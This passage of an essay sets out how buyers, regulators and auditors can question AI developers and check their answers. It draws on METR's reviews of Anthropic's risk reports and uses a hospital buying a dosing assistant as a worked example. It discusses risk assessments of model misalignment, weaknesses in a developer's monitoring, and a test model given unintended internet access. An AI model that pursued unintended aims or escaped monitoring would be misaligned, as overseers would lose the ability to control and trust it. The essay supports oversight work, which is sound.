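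But Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found that when these risk sections were still voluntary, companies in greater danger of being sued disclosed more risks, updated the text more from year to year and wrote it more readably than other companies. US law protected companies' forecasts if they came with meaningful warnings, which gave companies a reason to make their warnings specific. The gap between the two groups narrowed after regulators made the section compulsory in 2005.

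The two sets of findings fit together if companies write whatever protects them, whether that is a specific warning or a long generic list. For AI developers, this suggests that the threat of a penalty matters less than what the authority will accept as an adequate answer. The warning Google received in Australia showed every other company that a generic answer wouldn't be accepted.

This evidence is limited because companies answer a very open question in annual reports, roughly "What are your main risks?", and none of these studies tested precise questions with a penalty for omissions. Anthropic's prospectus became more explicit with each version, which is encouraging, but Anthropic is only one company.

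An authority can make it easier for a developer's lawyers to approve a useful answer by asking about past facts and letting the developer label estimates. It should also treat a prompt correction more leniently than an error someone else discovers. SB 53 already lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more. If Anthropic had expected a heavy fine for its incomplete count, it would have had a reason to stop looking.

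## Checking the answer against evidence the developer does not control

A penalty gives a developer a reason to tell the truth, but someone still has to check whether it did. Suppose a vendor writes that it tested version 4.1 of its dosing assistant on 400 questions and found three dangerous answers. A hospital can check this claim by asking for six kinds of evidence, each of which would expose different errors.

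| Evidence | What it could show to be false | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Very little, unless it conflicts with something already known | Any error or lie that the vendor repeats consistently |
| Signed statement | The same, but a named person now answers for it | A mistake that the signer believes |
| Document, such as the test report | The date, the version or the pass mark | Tests that the vendor left out of the file |
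| Raw logs | The count of three | Deleted logs, and questions that were too easy |
| Staff interviews | "We ran it only once" or "nobody objected" | Whatever staff don't know or won't risk saying |
| Outsider's own test | The error rate of the product itself | What the vendor did in the past |

The list is ordered roughly from the cheapest evidence to the most expensive, but the hospital doesn't always need the most expensive kind. If it wants to know whether the vendor tested the assistant before selling it, a dated report is better evidence than a new test.

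Even an unsigned statement can help if the asker has something to compare it with. In 2025 the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* that the answers made it more confident that its own results weren't misleading.

Documents let a second reader catch mistakes. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, based partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. In May, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about the overall risk. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but on other grounds, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model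 had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

Descriptions of tests can be wrong even when nobody is lying. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in some of the company's 2026 cybersecurity tests, the model had internet access although its instructions said it had none. An auditor should therefore ask for a test's records as well as its description.

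The auditor doesn't have to read every record. Suppose the vendor labelled 397 of its 400 answers safe, and 20 of those labels are wrong. A pharmacist who rereads 50 of the 397, picked at random, has about a 94% chance of finding at least one wrong label. If only five labels are wrong, the chance is about 49%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against large-scale misreporting but only weak evidence against a few errors.

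The pharmacist has to pick the sample, and should also check the total against a record that the vendor didn't write. If the vendor pays another company each time it uses that company's model, the bill should show roughly how much testing the vendor did. A vendor that ran the test five times and kept the best result could delete the other four sets of logs, but would find it harder to change its supplier's invoice.

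Large laboratories have so many logs that the search needs checking too. When Anthropic widened its search for security incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Anthropic found no new cases as serious as the four it already knew about. An auditor could test such a search by planting a few known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

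### October: METR reads Anthropic's report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with very different access for each review. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the danger that a model might pursue aims its developer never intended. The reviewers worked only from the private version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

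Anthropic argued in a report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

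A headline saying that METR agreed would have hidden most of this. Anthropic built its argument from eight main claims, and only the first is mainly about what the models are able to do. Most of the others are about how the models behave and whether safeguards would limit the damage. If the risk is low mainly because the models are too weak to do much harm, the conclusion may not survive the next model. A buyer or regulator should therefore ask what a "low" rating depends on:

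> If this model were as capable as you expect your next one to be, would you still rate the risk as low? What evidence would you rely on?

Access to the private report also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

### November: METR sees the internal data

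The second review was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

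*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's access in more detail. METR got scores for unreleased Anthropic models and the dates they became available to most employees. Those dates let METR place the models on the same timeline as public ones. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more than it had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

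In its public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than 2", although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. Asking "What is your central estimate, and what range do you consider plausible?" might have revealed most of this without an eleven-week investigation.

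METR itself estimated that, by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, and a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR. Its main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

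The interviews and polls were less useful for measuring the speed-up. Anthropic staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and on average they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, so the company's models don't improve 12 times faster.

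But the interviews did help explain the causes. One researcher described trying many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled, then without AI's contribution it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

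Readers can check very little of this. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

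| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's private risk report | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews |
| METR's own tests of unreleased models | None | None |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto the review or redact any of it | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the key evidence |
| Conclusion | Risk is low, mainly because capabilities are limited | Progress is about twice as fast, and the August report understated the speed-up |

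METR saw far more for the second document than for the first, which is presumably why Anthropic had more to remove. Someone who judged the two by their redactions would prefer the first, even though METR saw less for it. A lack of redactions is therefore not much of a recommendation unless the auditor also describes what it saw.

### What an auditor should disclose about its own work

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report include a card stating who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

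Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They gave each report a 0 for no information on a subject, 1 for the minimum and 2 for full information. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the auditors evaluated and 1.15 on how, but only 0.35 on access and resources. The average for how developers chose and paid the auditors was 0.15, because only three reports had any information on it. Even in those three, the information was mostly about the people who supplied human scores for comparison.

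None of the 20 reports specifies what changes, such as further training of the model, would make its findings obsolete. METR's October conclusion, which depends heavily on the models' capabilities staying limited, shows why readers need this information.

These scores measure only how thoroughly the reports were written. An auditor that had no outside review would get full marks for saying so and explaining why. A dishonest auditor could fill in a card with false information, although someone who knew the contract's terms could expose the lie.

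An auditor should settle at least six terms before starting and print them at the front of its report: the access level, the time available, the payment, who can block publication, who can redact what, and the exact model version. For the hospital's vendor, the result might look like this:

> We tested version 4.1, the version on sale on 1 December, from 3 to 21 November. Two of us worked on it full-time. We could read all test logs but could not switch off the vendor's filters. The vendor paid us a fixed fee before we began. It could remove trade secrets from our report but could not block publication. It removed two passages, and neither affected our conclusions. Our conclusions no longer apply if the vendor changes the underlying model.

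Without the sentence about filters, a reader might assume the auditors had tested what happens when someone bypasses the filters. The payment matters because an auditor that gets the rest of its fee on completion has a reason to avoid a quarrel. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. That removes one kind of pressure, but someone else has to pay for the staff.

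Some auditors' disclosures about redactions are also more helpful than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Both disclosures are honest, but only the first tells readers that they are missing nothing important.

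### Refusals, and the deadline of 31 December

A developer can also withhold access from an outside tester. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access, so nothing the institute might have found could have delayed the release. The institute did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

An asker should find out the reason for a refusal like this, because the reason determines what to ask for next. If the developer had no time, it can give the dates of its own tests. If it worried about leaks, it could have let the testers work on its premises. If another organisation ran similar tests, the developer can provide that organisation's report.

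> Which outside organisations tested your previous model but not this one before release? Why did each one not get access, and who ran the tests it would have run?

Anthropic and five other companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors, and they have until 31 December 2026 to do so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to work with outside "auditors or evaluators". By that description, Anthropic may have met the pledge by mid-October, when it was already working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

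A company can meet the deadline before any audit has taken place, but the terms of the audit should exist as soon as both sides sign the contract. On 1 January, a legislator or large customer could ask each company for the six terms above. If a company won't say whether it can block its auditor's report, they have a reason to trust that report less.

### Can an auditor be independent of the company that lets it in?

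In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest.

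METR also has a weaker, financial tie to developers. It acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR's high-access reviews seem to depend on Anthropic operationally, because METR can't do them unless Anthropic gives it access.

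METR's record is the best reply to Gyges. In 2026 it called one Anthropic report far from adequate, found the evidence in another insufficient, and concluded that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. An auditor under Anthropic's control would have been much less likely to publish these criticisms. METR also agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, but its agreement is weaker evidence than its criticisms, since a friendly auditor would have agreed too.

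Anthropic has since improved the terms. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, as it could with the October review. The new terms don't resolve Gyges's complaint that Anthropic could take the access away. A contract could help by setting a minimum period and requiring both sides to announce any early end and explain it.

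Confidentiality makes all of this harder to judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Scientists could then tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came close to this, because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment could not interpret it as well as she could.

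Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their research. This is a serious reason, because faster AI research could be dangerous. But Cotra points out that competitors learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents. If a developer redacts how it monitors its models, other developers can't copy what works. An auditor should therefore push harder to publish evidence about safeguards than about research speed.

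When evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator could review it and publish only whether it agrees with the first. A regulator may also be able to see the evidence. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the FTC plans to request information from METR. An evaluator whose files may end up with a regulator has more reason to keep careful notes, but developers may also share less with it.

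### A scoring sheet

Most people who question a developer will never have inside access, but they can score the replies. The sheet below has five criteria. A reply gets 2 points for meeting a criterion, 1 for partly meeting it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the hospital asks three vendors, "In your latest test of the version you would sell us, how many answers about doses were dangerous, out of how many, and who checked them?" Here are three invented replies:

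> **Vendor A:** Patient safety comes first. Our clinicians test every release, and hospitals across the country rely on our assistant.

> **Vendor B:** In June our pharmacists checked 400 answers from version 3.9 and found three dangerous ones. We have since released version 4.1. The report is available on request.

> **Vendor C:** In November the pharmacy department of a university hospital tested version 4.1, which we would supply to you, on 400 questions of its own. The department found nine dangerous answers. We attach its report and the name of the pharmacist in charge. You may attach this reply to the contract.

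| Criterion | What earns 2 points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | A version, a count and a total | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Evidenced | The record itself is attached | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Current | The result is for the version on offer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent | An outsider chose the questions and checked the answers | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Consequential | The reply could change the decision, and the vendor loses something if it is false | 0 | 1 | 2 |

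Vendor C gets 10 points although its assistant made three times as many dangerous errors as vendor B's, because the sheet measures how far the hospital can rely on the answer, not how safe the product is. If the hospital's limit is 1%, it should turn down vendor C's product, which made dangerous errors in 9 of 400 answers, or 2.25%. It can't conclude that vendor B's product is safer, since B's pharmacists may have asked easier questions and tested a version that B no longer offers.

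The total can also be misleading. Vendor B's 0 for "current" means that the hospital knows almost nothing about version 4.1, even though the total of 4 points looks like a partial success. It is safer to look at the lowest score first and send a follow-up question about it.

### When to follow up, and what silence should cost

The asker should decide on the rules before reading any replies, so that it can't relax them for a vendor it likes. These would suit most purchases:

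1. **Check public documents first.** If the vendor has already published the answer, record it and move on.
2. **Ask once more.** Quote the part of the question that the vendor missed and allow ten working days.
3. **Record "not measured", "withheld" and silence separately.** Never enter a blank as a "no", as Anthropic did with its survey.
4. **If the answer is "not measured", test or restrict.** The vendor can run the test, the hospital can run its own, or the product can stay out of the work in question.
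5. **If the answer is "withheld", offer a confidential route.** If the vendor won't show the evidence even to an outsider under a confidentiality agreement, treat that as silence.
6. **After a second silence, assume the worst plausible answer.** Make the decision that this answer would lead to, and tell the vendor why.
7. **Ask for stronger evidence only where it could change the decision.** The hospital may need logs to check an error rate, but a signed statement is probably enough for the date of the next update.

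Under the sixth rule, the hospital, not its patients, should decide who bears the risk of not knowing. The hospital can apply the rule without believing that the vendor is hiding something. If there is no other supplier, it can still apply the rule by switching off the feature the question was about.

Under these rules, the hospital would write back to vendor B and ask for the June report and a result for version 4.1. If B replied that it hadn't tested 4.1, the hospital could run its own 300 questions and keep the assistant away from patients until it had the results. If B sent nothing within ten working days, the hospital would assume a rate above 1% and reject the product.
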